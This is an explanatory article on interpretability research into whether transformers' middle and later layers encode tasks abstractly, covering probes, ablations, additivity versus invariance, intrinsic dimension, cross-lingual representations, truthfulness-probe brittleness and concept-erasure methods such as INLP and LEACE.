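# Whether task information in the middle and later layers of transformers is abstract and survives the removal of surface features

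## What it means for task information to be abstract

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model can translate, add numbers or name opposites, and people can pose each of these tasks in different ways, such as in English or French, or as an open or multiple-choice question. The model has to identify the task from the text somewhere between input and output.

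One hypothesis is that by the middle or later layers, the model represents the task in an abstract form that does not depend on the prompt's wording. If so, removing information about the language, the prompt format or particular words from the model's internal state should barely reduce its performance. A detector trained to recognise a task from English prompts should also recognise it from French ones.

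### Layers and the residual stream

For every token position the model keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, and every layer adds something to it. This running total is the residual stream. Its value at one position after one layer is the hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of a layer as a sum, which in simplified notation is

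h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) stands for the hidden states after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) for what the layer's attention heads add, and M(ℓ) for what its multi-layer perceptron adds. (The equation leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.) An attention head's basic job, in the account of *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), is retrieval: it fetches relevant information from the residual stream, including the stream at earlier positions. The perceptron works on one position at a time and computes new features from what it finds there. Applying the equation again and again, from the first layer up, gives

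h(ℓ) = h(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where h(0) encodes the input tokens themselves. So a layer can only add. It has no separate operation for deleting, and whatever surface detail an early layer wrote stays in the total unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a score for each possible next token. The last few layers therefore have to put the hidden state into a form that predicts a particular token. The middle layers, roughly the central third, don't have to do this, so evidence about one group may not apply to the other.

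### The antonym task in three forms

In-context learning is the ability of a model to perform a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Naming opposites is a convenient case:

| Form | Prompt | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, open | hot → cold, big → small, clean → | dirty |
| French, open | chaud → froid, grand → petit, propre → | sale |
| English, multiple choice | hot: (a) late (b) cold (c) weak (d) empty → b; clean: (a) small (b) early (c) dirty (d) dark → | c |

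Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, studied antonyms in these three forms, using longer prompts. The task information in a hidden state specifies which mapping to apply, in this case "give the opposite". Surface features are properties of how the prompt expresses the task, and they can change while the task stays the same.

Changing a task from open-ended to multiple choice changes the layout of the prompt and makes the answer a letter. It also means the model has to select the right word from the prompt instead of producing it. Opiełka and colleagues therefore list these as separate attributes of a task. A model that treats "antonym, open" and "antonym, multiple choice" differently may be responding to any of them.

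An experimenter can also keep the surface features and remove the task. Opiełka and colleagues use prompts such as house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?. These keep the language, layout and answer words of the original prompts, but their word pairs share no relation. With both kinds of change, an experimenter can test which parts of a hidden state depend on the task and which depend on how it is expressed.

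### Reading hidden states and changing them

Much of this research starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. French text would then move the hidden state further along a "French" direction than English text does. If w is a vector of length one in that direction, the distance of a hidden state h along it is the projection w·h. For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the projection is 3. Subtracting 3w from h leaves (0, 4), which has a projection of 0. Subtracting each hidden state's own projection in this way removes all differences between them along w. Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds for some concepts and fails for others.

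A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from hidden states. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers for each possible label and picks the label with the highest total. If a probe can tell French prompts from English ones at some layer, the language is decodable there, but this doesn't show that any later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that the hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing. We should expect such leftovers because layers only add to the residual stream.

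To test whether a model uses information, researchers perform ablations, in which they remove or replace part of the model's computation and record what happens to the output. Zero ablation sets the chosen activation to zero, which is simple, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a reference set of inputs, which need not resemble the activation on any of them. Resample ablation copies in the activation from another input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation inserts one average state, whereas resampling inserts states that really occurred and averages their effects.

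Mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs, so the choice of reference set determines what a test of abstraction removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts the preservation of constant information as an advantage of these methods. Suppose a researcher replaces the hidden state at the final arrow of the antonym prompt with a mean over reference prompts. If these are antonym prompts, half English and half French, the mean favours neither language but still contains "antonym". If they are English prompts for fifty different tasks, the mean keeps English but loses "antonym".

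### Two definitions of abstraction

Opiełka and colleagues define abstraction in their 2025 paper as conceptual invariance. Let x be a prompt that expresses a concept, let f(x) be the network's encoding of it, and let T be a set of changes that preserve the concept, such as translating the prompt or reformatting it. The encoding is invariant if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every t in T

All three forms of the antonym task would then produce the same vector. The paper compares this with image networks that encode an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

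This is a very strong demand to make of a whole hidden state. A model that has read the French prompt must answer "sale", and if its state at the final position contained no information about the language, later layers could only recover it by attending to the prompt. The demand is more reasonable for a single component, since the output of one attention head can be independent of the language while another head's output encodes it. Opiełka and colleagues apply their test to the outputs of selected heads.

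The same difficulty came up earlier in neuroscience. In a conference abstract for the 28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting (2019), Marcus Benna observes that a group of neurons could represent an abstract variable by discarding everything about the specific example, but could then represent only one such variable. Benna describes an alternative geometry that represents several abstract variables at once and still supports generalisation to new examples. Recordings from monkeys learning and relearning a task showed geometry of this kind.

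Additivity is a definition in that spirit. It lets the surface information stay, provided that it stays separate:

hidden state = overall mean + task part + surface part

In an additive model, the hidden state is the sum of a task part, which depends only on the task, and a surface part, which depends only on the surface form. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, model small transformers this way, with the current token in place of the surface form. They require the interaction between the two parts to be negligible. An interaction is a contribution beyond the two parts that is specific to one combination of task and surface form, such as antonyms in French. Without interactions, switching from English to French moves the hidden state by the same vector whatever the task. Invariance is the special case in which the surface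 part is also zero.

A representation can also change with the format in a less orderly way. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors (sums of the attention-head outputs that most help a model perform a task) differ sharply between open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same relation.

### Why an interaction makes deletion harmful

An invented example illustrates the difference between additivity and interaction. It has two tasks, antonym and synonym, and two languages, English and French. Each hidden state consists of two numbers, and the overall mean is (5, 5). In the additive case, antonym adds (2, 0) to the mean and synonym adds (−2, 0), while English adds (0, 1) and French adds (0, −1). In the interacting case, the first numbers of the two French states are swapped. Deleting the language means setting the second number to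 its mean, 5.

| Prompt | Additive | Additive, language deleted | Interacting | Interacting, language deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antonym, English | (7, 6) | (7, 5) | (7, 6) | (7, 5) |
| Antonym, French | (7, 4) | (7, 5) | (3, 4) | (3, 5) |
| Synonym, English | (3, 6) | (3, 5) | (3, 6) | (3, 5) |
| Synonym, French | (3, 4) | (3, 5) | (7, 4) | (7, 5) |

In the additive model, a later layer can get the task from the first number alone, where 7 means antonym and 3 means synonym. Deleting the language doesn't change that number.

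In the interacting model, a 7 means antonym if the prompt is English and synonym if it is French. Before the deletion, the four states are all different, so a multilayer perceptron can combine the two numbers and get every case right. After the deletion, antonym-in-English and synonym-in-French are both (7, 5), and no later computation on that state can separate them, so the model would pick the right task half of the time.

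The interaction can be measured as a share of the total variation. In both models, every state lies at a squared distance of 5 from the mean, with 4 coming from the first number and 1 from the second. In the additive model, the task accounts for the 4. In the interacting model, both tasks average out to (5, 5), so the task part is zero and the interaction accounts for the 4, or 80 percent of the variation. Real models can fall anywhere between these extremes. Yan and colleagues measured a share of this kind and found it small in most layers of their small transformers. A small share supports the idea that task information is abstract but does not prove it, because later layers might depend on a part of the hidden state that varies very little.

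Additivity also doesn't guarantee that every method of deletion preserves the task information. Suppose English adds (1, 1) and French adds (−1, −1). The model is still additive, and subtracting exactly those vectors leaves the task information intact. But projecting out the whole (1, 1) direction removes part of it. Antonym's contribution changes from (2, 0) to (1, −1), and a later layer that reads the first number gets 6 against 4 instead of 7 against 3. If the task and the language lay along the same line, the projection would remove the task information entirely. A loss of performance after a deletion can therefore come from an interaction between task and language or from an overlap between their directions.

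### Three claims inside the hypothesis

The hypothesis contains three claims that experiments can test separately:

1. The model encodes a task alike across surface forms. The three antonym prompts should give the same vector, or vectors that differ by a shift that doesn't depend on the task.
2. Deleting surface features leaves performance intact.
3. Deleting the task part destroys performance.

The middle claim, harmless deletion, is the most striking, but it is weak evidence on its own. Barez and colleagues explain that performance may stay the same even if the model used the deleted information, because a redundant copy or an alternative pathway may preserve the behaviour. In the antonym task, for example, a researcher may erase "French" from the hidden state at the final arrow in one layer, but an attention head in the next layer may retrieve it from "chaud → froid". The erasure may also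 have been incomplete.

And a model with no abstraction at all can pass. Imagine one that stores antonym-in-English on one axis, antonym-in-French on a second, and a marker for the language on a third. Setting the marker to zero leaves both entries where they were, and the model goes on answering correctly, although its two versions of "antonym" have nothing in common. (A probe could still read the language off the first two axes, which is a good reason to check with a fresh probe whether a deletion worked.)

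A model can perform well on a concept without a shared encoding of it, at least as far as linear methods can tell. Opiełka and colleagues tested the concepts "previous" and "next" in Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model. The model got 98 percent right on items from familiar lists (Monday → Tuesday) and 62 percent on items that asked for the letter or word just before or after a marker. The researchers then scored every attention head by how closely the similarities among its outputs matched the concept, regardless of the form of the question. The best score for "previous" and "next" was 0.16, against 0.75 for verbal concepts such as antonym. The model also did badly on puzzles that required "next" in a rearranged alphabet, with accuracy falling from 35 percent with the ordinary alphabet to zero at ten permutations. The researchers concede that the model might encode these concepts in a nonlinear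 form that their method misses. Still, the results with rearranged alphabets suggest that the model had learnt particular lists more than a general idea of succession.

Testing whether the task part is necessary partly makes up for the weakness of harmless deletion, because it shows that the experimenter's method can do damage when it removes something the model needs. But a crude enough intervention will break anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the damage with that from ablating random components of the same size, and measuring the effect on other behaviours too. A convincing result for antonyms would be a deletion that stops the model from naming opposites in all three forms but leaves it able to give synonyms and plurals, while a random deletion of the same size does very little.

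A shared encoding without the other two results would also be inconclusive, because the model might form a language-independent representation of "antonym" but not use it to produce its answers.

### Surface is relative to the task

Whether a feature counts as surface depends on the task. Word class (noun, verb, adjective) is irrelevant to working out 7 + 5, and a model that lost the distinction could still answer 12. But the distinction matters constantly for predicting the next word of ordinary text, since an adjective or a noun can follow "the" and a finite verb hardly ever does. Removing word class from a model could therefore leave its arithmetic intact while severely damaging its general prediction. A finding of "almost no loss" means little unless the reader knows which task the researchers measured.

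In some tasks, nothing in the input is merely a surface feature. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes an attempt to remove layers of information, such as the instructions or the content of the stimuli, from the text of psychology experiments and measure how much worse language models then predicted people's responses. This was possible for only 32 of the 46 experiments. In a memory experiment, for example, the word on the screen is what people have to recall, so replacing "APPLE" with "a word" destroys the task. The study altered prompts, not hidden states, but the same limit applies to removing surface features from hidden states.

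The study also measures the damage sensibly, by dividing the rise in prediction loss after a deletion by the gap between the original loss and the loss from pure guessing. A result of 0 means the deletion did not raise the loss, and 1 means the model has fallen to chance. In six experiments the result was above 1, meaning the models did worse than guessing once part of the prompt was deleted.

In the additive model of Yan and colleagues, the task and the current token are separable, but the transformer may need both. In one of their synthetic tasks, each token is the roll of a loaded die, and once the transformer knows the die, the last roll doesn't help it predict the next one. In another, each token depends on the one before. Removing the token part should therefore hurt predictions in the second task but not in the first. Similarly, the query word "clean" in the antonym prompt is not part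 of the relation "opposite of", but the transformer needs it to find the answer.

Language is irrelevant to the relation between hot and cold, but it determines whether an answer should be "dirty" or its French equivalent, "sale". *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) presents evidence that multilingual models process equivalent queries in different languages with shared internal circuits, and that changing a small set of language features in the final layers is enough to change the language of the output. Language might then be a surface feature that can be removed in the middle layers but a necessary part of the answer in the last ones.

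## What probes and geometry show layer by layer

Around 2019, researchers trained probes on the layers of BERT, an early transformer from Google, and found that surface features such as sentence length were easiest to read in the low layers, grammar in the middle layers and meaning in the higher ones. The account of the higher layers needs revising for more recent language models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean and colleagues (2025) compared layers as sources of features for other tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts, and found that middle layers often worked better than the last one.

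### A high-dimensional phase

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed update of the older picture in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied five 32-layer models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral). Their main measure is intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of hidden states varies locally. Each hidden state in these models has 4,096 numbers, but if all the states lay on a curved sheet, two numbers would be enough to locate each one, and the intrinsic dimension would be 2.

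The distances between neighbouring states give an estimate of their dimension. In d dimensions, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d. Doubling the number of neighbours therefore multiplies the distance by 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a sheet and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The estimator divides each state's distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour by its distance to its k-th, and finds the d that best fits these ratios. Cheng and colleagues chose a k at which the estimate was stable, because noise can hide the true dimension at very short distances.

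Researchers fed each model 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a large mixed text collection, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. The intrinsic dimension of these states was on the order of ten, far below the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models it rose to a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT the peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the dimension stayed low in every layer. In Pythia, the peak grew during training. So the peak depends on something the models learn about ordered text.

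The accuracy of small nonlinear probes for sentence length began to fall sharply at or shortly before the start of the peak. Similar probes for grammar and meaning, which tested whether a sentence was well formed, whether it was coherent and whether its events came in a plausible order, generally reached their final accuracy within the peak and stayed there. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments did the same. In OPT, which has a late peak, all these changes also came later, which makes a coincidence less likely. An earlier peak also went with better next-token prediction. The rank correlation between the peak's onset and the prediction error was 0.65 over 15 combinations of model and corpus, though these are hardly independent because they include only five models.

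This is good evidence that surface features become harder to read in the middle layers. But the phrase "middle or later layers" is too loose, because the accuracy of probes for particular words in the passage fell during the rise in dimension and tended to rise again after the peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model is by then preparing its output. Their probes tested properties of a passage of text, not which task a prompt poses or whether the model stores a task similarly when its surface form changes.

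### Training a probe on English and testing it on French

Cross-condition generalisation is a test for that. The experimenter trains a probe under some surface conditions and tests it under others. In the invented two-number states, English antonym is at (7, 6) and English synonym is at (3, 6), so a linear probe trained on English can learn the rule "antonym if the first number is above 5". The table applies this rule to French in three versions of the model. The last version is additive, but in it French also shifts every state by −4 along the first number.

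| Version | Antonym, French | Synonym, French | English probe on French | Probe retrained on French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | (7, 4) | (3, 4) | 100% | 100% |
| Interacting | (3, 4) | (7, 4) | 0% | 100% |
| Additive, French shifted | (3, 4) | (−1, 4) | 50% | 100% |

A probe retrained on French decodes the task in all three versions, so high accuracy within each language doesn't distinguish them. An English probe tested on French does distinguish them, but it also fails in the shifted version, where the task moves the state by the same vector in both languages and only the probe's threshold is wrong.

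The parallelism score distinguishes these failures. It is the cosine of the angle between two difference vectors, one for each language, where each vector is the average antonym state minus the average synonym state. In the additive version both vectors are (4, 0), so the score is 1. The shifted version also scores 1. In the interacting version the French vector is (−4, 0), so the score is −1. Poor transfer with a high parallelism score therefore suggests that the task and language directions overlap, while a low score suggests that task and language interact.

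Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derived how the two measures are related. Let α be the parallelism score, D the distance between the average antonym and synonym states in French, and σ the spread of the French states along the probe's direction. If that spread is roughly normal, and one first centres the French states on their own midpoint, the English probe's error rate on French is about

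Φ(−α · D / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose D is six times σ. With α = 1 the probe gets about 0.1 percent of the French cases wrong, with α = 0.5 about 7 percent, and with α = 0 half of them. A probe can thus transfer with 93 percent accuracy although the directions for "antonym" in the two languages are 60 degrees apart. Good transfer shows that the languages share part of the task direction, which is a weaker claim than additivity.

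Another of their formulas, α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), shows how much weaker the interaction is than the task part. In a symmetrical case with two tasks and two surface forms, ν is the variation due to the interaction divided by the variation due to the task. At α = 0.5, ν is 1/3, so the interaction is a third as large as the task part.

### The same rule in different words

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a cross-condition test with vocabulary as the surface feature. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow the same pattern, ABBA, but share no words. Each prompt contained two complete examples of one of six four-word patterns and the first three words of a third. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the pattern in one vocabulary and tested it in the other. In Qwen3-8B, their main model, transfer was best in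 the middle layers. Probes for the last visible word did worse at about the same depth.

Both probes received a layer's update, the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, instead of the hidden state. The results therefore show that the middle layers add information about the pattern and relatively little about the word. They don't show that abstract information replaces surface information, because information about the word may still be in the stream from an earlier layer.

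Another of their measures, centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities among the states from one vocabulary with the similarities among the states from the other. This alignment was also higher in the middle layers. However, the prompts for this measure mixed three-word and four-word patterns, so some of the alignment could come from length, which the probe experiment held constant.

Zhang and colleagues also found that intrinsic dimension falls in the middle layers, which they interpret as a sign of compact, rule-like representations. Cheng and colleagues found a peak in roughly the same layers and also interpreted it as a sign of abstraction. These findings conflict if both groups measured the same thing.

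The two papers probably didn't measure the same thing. Both estimate dimension from the distances between neighbouring points, but they used very different sets of points. Cheng and colleagues took one state from each of 10,000 separate passages. Zhang and colleagues took states from the model's answers to 50 school maths problems, up to 30 tokens per answer, which gives at most 1,500 states, many of them from successive steps of the same answer. The higher figure describes how a model's states vary across texts in general, and the lower one how they vary while it solves one kind of problem. A model could have many dimensions for English in general and few for arithmetic. The papers may also have measured at different depths, which would matter because the dimension in Cheng's models drops after about layer 20 and then rises to a smaller peak near the end. Running both estimators on the same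 states would show whether they disagree.

Intrinsic dimension doesn't measure abstraction, because it falls when a layer drops surface detail and rises when a layer computes new features of meaning. The evidence for abstraction in both studies comes mainly from probes, which give broadly similar results. Abstract properties are easy to decode from the middle layers.

Zhang and colleagues also removed components. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a middle layer tended to have the largest effect, even if they skipped it only while the model processed the prompt and restored it for the answer. They then ranked attention heads by how the sizes of their outputs varied together over the course of an answer. The ranking ran from "composition" heads, which carry information available only from a pair of heads together, to "preservation"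 heads, which carry information that each head in the pair has on its own. In all five models they tested, zeroing the composition heads first reduced accuracy on maths problems faster than zeroing the preservation heads first. It usually also reduced accuracy faster than zeroing randomly chosen heads.

So the composition heads matter for solving these problems. But they are concentrated in the middle layers, while the random heads came from every layer except the first and last, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a head's role from the effect of its depth. Random heads from the same layers would have been a better control. Zeroing a head also removes everything it contributes, including surface detail, so the drop in accuracy can't show that the model lost a vocabulary-independent rule in particular.

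### Inferring a hidden context

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment that more closely matches the idea of task information. In each trial the model reads one of four made-up words, such as "baf", and answers "left" or "right". The prompt then gives the correct answer and its reward. Every correct answer in one of two hidden contexts is wrong in the other, and the context switches without notice. A model that has learned this structure needs to see only one unexpected correct answer to reverse its answers for all four words, including those that haven't appeared since the switch. The context is the task information because it determines which answer goes with each word. The word itself is a surface feature, so a probe for context should transfer from some words to others.

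Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They classified a session as showing inference if the model beat chance on the first such word after each switch. Only 16.2 percent qualified. To test the hidden states, they trained a probe to tell the two contexts apart on one pair of words and tested it on the other pair. They also trained probes to identify the word in one context and tested them in the other. The table gives the averages for sessions without and with inference.

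| What the probe reads | Ordinary accuracy | Cross-condition accuracy | Parallelism score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word, all layers used | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.954, 0.966 |
| Context, all layers used | 0.788, 0.862 | 0.754, 0.850 | 0.407, 0.495 |
| Context, upper third | 0.843, 0.922 | 0.814, 0.916 | 0.451, 0.534 |

(The researchers left out the embedding layer and the last layer, so "upper third" does not include the final hidden state.)

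The surface feature remains. Probes could read the word almost perfectly whether or not the model had worked out the contexts, and the encoding of words was well established in the lower layers and stayed fairly stable above them. When inference succeeded, the context became easier to read across words. This is much closer to additivity than to invariance, but still some way from clean additivity. The parallelism score of 0.534 corresponds to an angle of nearly 60 degrees, although noise in the averages also lowers the score. The shared encoding was strongest in the upper third of the layers, which differs from the middle-layer peak in Zhang's experiment and fits a task in which the model has to use the context for its next token.

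Some of the difference between the paired figures in the columns may come from model size, because Zeng and Wang pooled sessions from different models. Larger models showed inference more often, and contexts were also easier to read in them.

They also tried to produce the geometry directly by fine-tuning the models with an objective that rewarded only parallel difference vectors, with no training on the answers. The share of sessions with inference rose to 43.2 percent. Applying the objective to the lower layers alone raised accuracy on the first new word after a switch by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 17 points for the middle layers and 21 for the higher ones. This is better evidence than a correlation, but the objective used the true context of every trial to select which vectors to make parallel, so the models may have improved because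 the training taught them to keep track of the context.

### Translations meet in the middle

Language is the surface feature with the clearest layer-by-layer pattern. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that models represent different languages, and other kinds of input such as code and images, in one shared space where inputs with similar meanings lie close together. For 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences, they computed the cosine similarity between the two sentences' hidden states at the last token in each layer. Because any two states in a layer may point in much the same direction, they subtracted the average similarity of non-translation pairs. The remaining similarity was highest in the middle layers of Llama 2 and Llama 3, which trained mostly on English, of Baichuan 2, which trained mostly on Chinese, and of BLOOM,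 which has no dominant language.

A shared space for meaning can still favor one language. Wu and colleagues examined this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an intermediate hidden state, as if it came from the last layer, to get a probability for each token. For 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia, they compared the probabilities of the actual next Chinese token and its English translation. In the early layers of Llama 3, neither token was more probable than chance. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was clearly more probable. In Baichuan 2, English text instead passed through states closer to Chinese. In BLOOM, no language dominated the middle layers.

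The arithmetic results are harder to explain by matching words. The hidden state for "5+3" was more similar to the one for "two plus six" than to those for expressions with other values, even though the two expressions share no numbers.

This is strong evidence for the abstraction hypothesis in the middle layers, but it gives reason for caution about the last layers, where the input language dominates again. It also does not show invariance. Hidden states can be more similar than a baseline and still contain a large language-specific part, and an encoding that leans towards English is itself a kind of surface feature. Finally, the translations share the meaning of a sentence, which is different from a mapping from input to output.

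### Why depth should help, and when

None of these measurements explains why a network should learn parallel directions at all. Yang and colleagues give an exact account for a very simple case, a linear network that learns from examples with two binary features, such as shape and colour. Training a network with one hidden layer ends in perfect parallelism if either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction between the features. With L hidden layers, and equal gains in all of them, the parallelism α at layer ℓ obeys

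arctanh α(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) · arctanh α(input) + (ℓ/L) · arctanh α(L)

Each layer brings the geometry of the inputs closer to that of the targets, so depth increases abstraction when the targets are more abstract than the inputs, as they are when the labels simply name the shape and the colour. For example, if the inputs have a parallelism of 0 and the last hidden layer reaches 0.9, a layer halfway up has 0.63.

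A language model's targets are tokens, and the right token depends on the combination of meaning and language. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that interactions in the targets may not be negligible in next-token prediction. In their formula, parallelism also rises or falls steadily from input to output, so the formula can't produce a peak in the middle layers like the one Wu and colleagues found for translations. Explaining that peak will require a theory in which early and late layers have different functions.

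They proved that two common types of nonlinearity weaken parallelism in very wide networks. To test this prediction in a current model, they took Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and replaced the nonlinearity in the perceptron just before the final hidden state with one that passes its input through unchanged. They tested 18 bilingual concepts, such as the difference between English and Spanish, using 80 word pairs for each (man, hombre). Parallelism rose for all 18. Probe transfer improved or held steady for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. For language to be additive, the direction from English to Spanish must be consistent, but the size of the gain suggests that this nonlinearity is only a small obstacle to that.

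### Truthfulness probes fail on unfamiliar wording

The strongest contrary evidence concerns facts. Earlier researchers had found that probes can tell true statements from false ones using a model's hidden states. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether this holds when the wording changes. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have"), negation and machine translation into French and Spanish, then trained and tested new probes on each altered version. This test is lenient, like retraining on French in the antonym table, because a failure can't come from a probe that learnt the wrong direction on the original wording.

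They tried three methods on ten models. Two were probes on the hidden state at a statement's last token, one linear and one a small neural network. For the third, P(True), they asked the model whether the statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, without using hidden states. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On simple statements in their original wording, all three methods scored at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B.

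The scores fell as the wording became less familiar. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when the model gives a text's tokens low probabilities. They then fitted a line to the scores, and a more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Model and method | True-False (simple statements) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (science) | MMLU (exams) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
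| Llama 3.1 8B, linear | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, nonlinear | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, linear | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, nonlinear | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, P(True) | −0.37 | −1.36 | −0.73 | −0.92 |

For the 8B model, the linear and nonlinear probes declined at almost the same rate, so allowing for a more complicated encoding made little difference. The larger model did worse on both kinds of probe but generally better on P(True), which suggests that a model can use information that a probe at one position doesn't find. Gemma 3 4B was an exception to the decline on three of the four datasets, where the nonlinear probe had slopes close to zero. Negation also barely affected the probes on hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B, though it lowered P(True).

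The slopes are better for ranking than for exact comparison. Many are below −1, which is impossible for a fully standardised slope with a single predictor, although Haller and colleagues call them standardised. A shallow slope can also come from a probe that was poor from the start, which is why they left Llama 3.2 1B, whose initial score was 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes. If a larger model's perplexity changes less under the same typos, its slope will be steeper for the same loss of accuracy.

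Some of the alterations may change more than the surface. A typo or a machine translation can corrupt the name that a fact depends on. The researchers also chose the layer that worked best on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, where another layer might have worked better. Still, the decline was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in the ordinary test, so it isn't confined to facts the model didn't know.

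Translation markedly reduced the accuracy of the probes, though it hardly raised perplexity. This is awkward for the semantic hub but can still be compatible with it. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" have nearly the same topic and most of the same words, so a French translation of either may have a representation close to both, and the small difference that marks one as false may be lost. Similarity between translations therefore shows that they share a broad meaning, but not necessarily everything a task needs.

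It is less clear how far this counts against abstract task information, because truthfulness here is a property of a statement's content rather than of the task. A model could represent the task "judge whether this is true" in the same way for clean and misspelt text and still fail to retrieve the relevant fact. The results do rule out the broader hypothesis that the middle and last layers hold everything important in a form independent of wording.

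### What reading alone leaves open

Most of these studies read hidden states at a single position, usually the last token of the text. A falling probe score at that position doesn't mean that the model no longer uses a surface feature, because later attention heads can still retrieve the feature from earlier positions.

A high score also doesn't mean that the model uses what the probe found. The English-like states in Llama 3 could have been a by-product of training on so much English. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues altered the shared space using English and found that the output changed predictably even when the input was not English. A probe for context that transfers to new words raises the same doubt, because the model's later layers may use a different direction, or separate encodings for each word that happen to share a component. Experiments that erase properties from hidden states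 have found little correlation between how accurately a probe decodes a property and how much the model depends on it.

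## How a feature is removed from a layer

Researchers can test whether a model needs a feature by erasing it from the hidden states at one layer and running the later layers on the result. An eraser is a function r that takes a hidden state x and returns an edited state r(x). Classifiers should no longer be able to detect the feature in r(x), but the other information in x should be unchanged, which is harder to achieve. If an eraser meant to remove the prompt's language also damages the task information, the model can appear to depend on that language even when its task representations are fully abstract.

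### Projecting out directions

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, starts with a linear probe for the feature. If w is the vector of the probe's weights, multiplying every hidden state by

P = I − wwᵀ / (wᵀw)

removes the state's component along w and keeps the rest. (I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.) The researcher then trains a new probe on the edited states, removes its direction as well, and continues until a new probe does no better than guessing. After k rounds the eraser is r(x) = Pₖ…P₂P₁x.

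INLP often needs many rounds because the direction that best detects a feature is generally not the direction along which the feature moves the hidden state. A probe gives weight to any number that helps it cancel noise, even if the feature has no effect on that number. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to erase word class (18 categories) from BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common category.

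Mean projection takes its direction from the hidden states themselves. For a feature with two values, let d be the difference between the average state for one value and the average state for the other, and let μ be the overall average. Then

r(x) = x − d · dᵀ(x − μ) / (dᵀd)

One step is enough to make the two averages equal. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) extends the idea to features with more than two values.

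### LEACE and its guarantee

Belrose and colleagues proved that a feature is linearly erased, meaning no linear classifier can predict it better than a constant guess, if and only if every class has the same average hidden state. An equivalent condition is that the feature has zero covariance with every number in the hidden state, where covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together.

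With a convex loss, such as the cross-entropy that researchers normally use to train probes, a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if every class has the same average state. The classifier's average output for the French prompts is the same as its output for the average French state, and varying the outputs around their average can't lower a convex loss. So the classifier can do no better than if every state were replaced by its class average, and when those averages are equal, it would give every prompt the same answer. If the averages differ, shifting the weights slightly towards the difference lowers the cross-entropy below that of the best constant guess.

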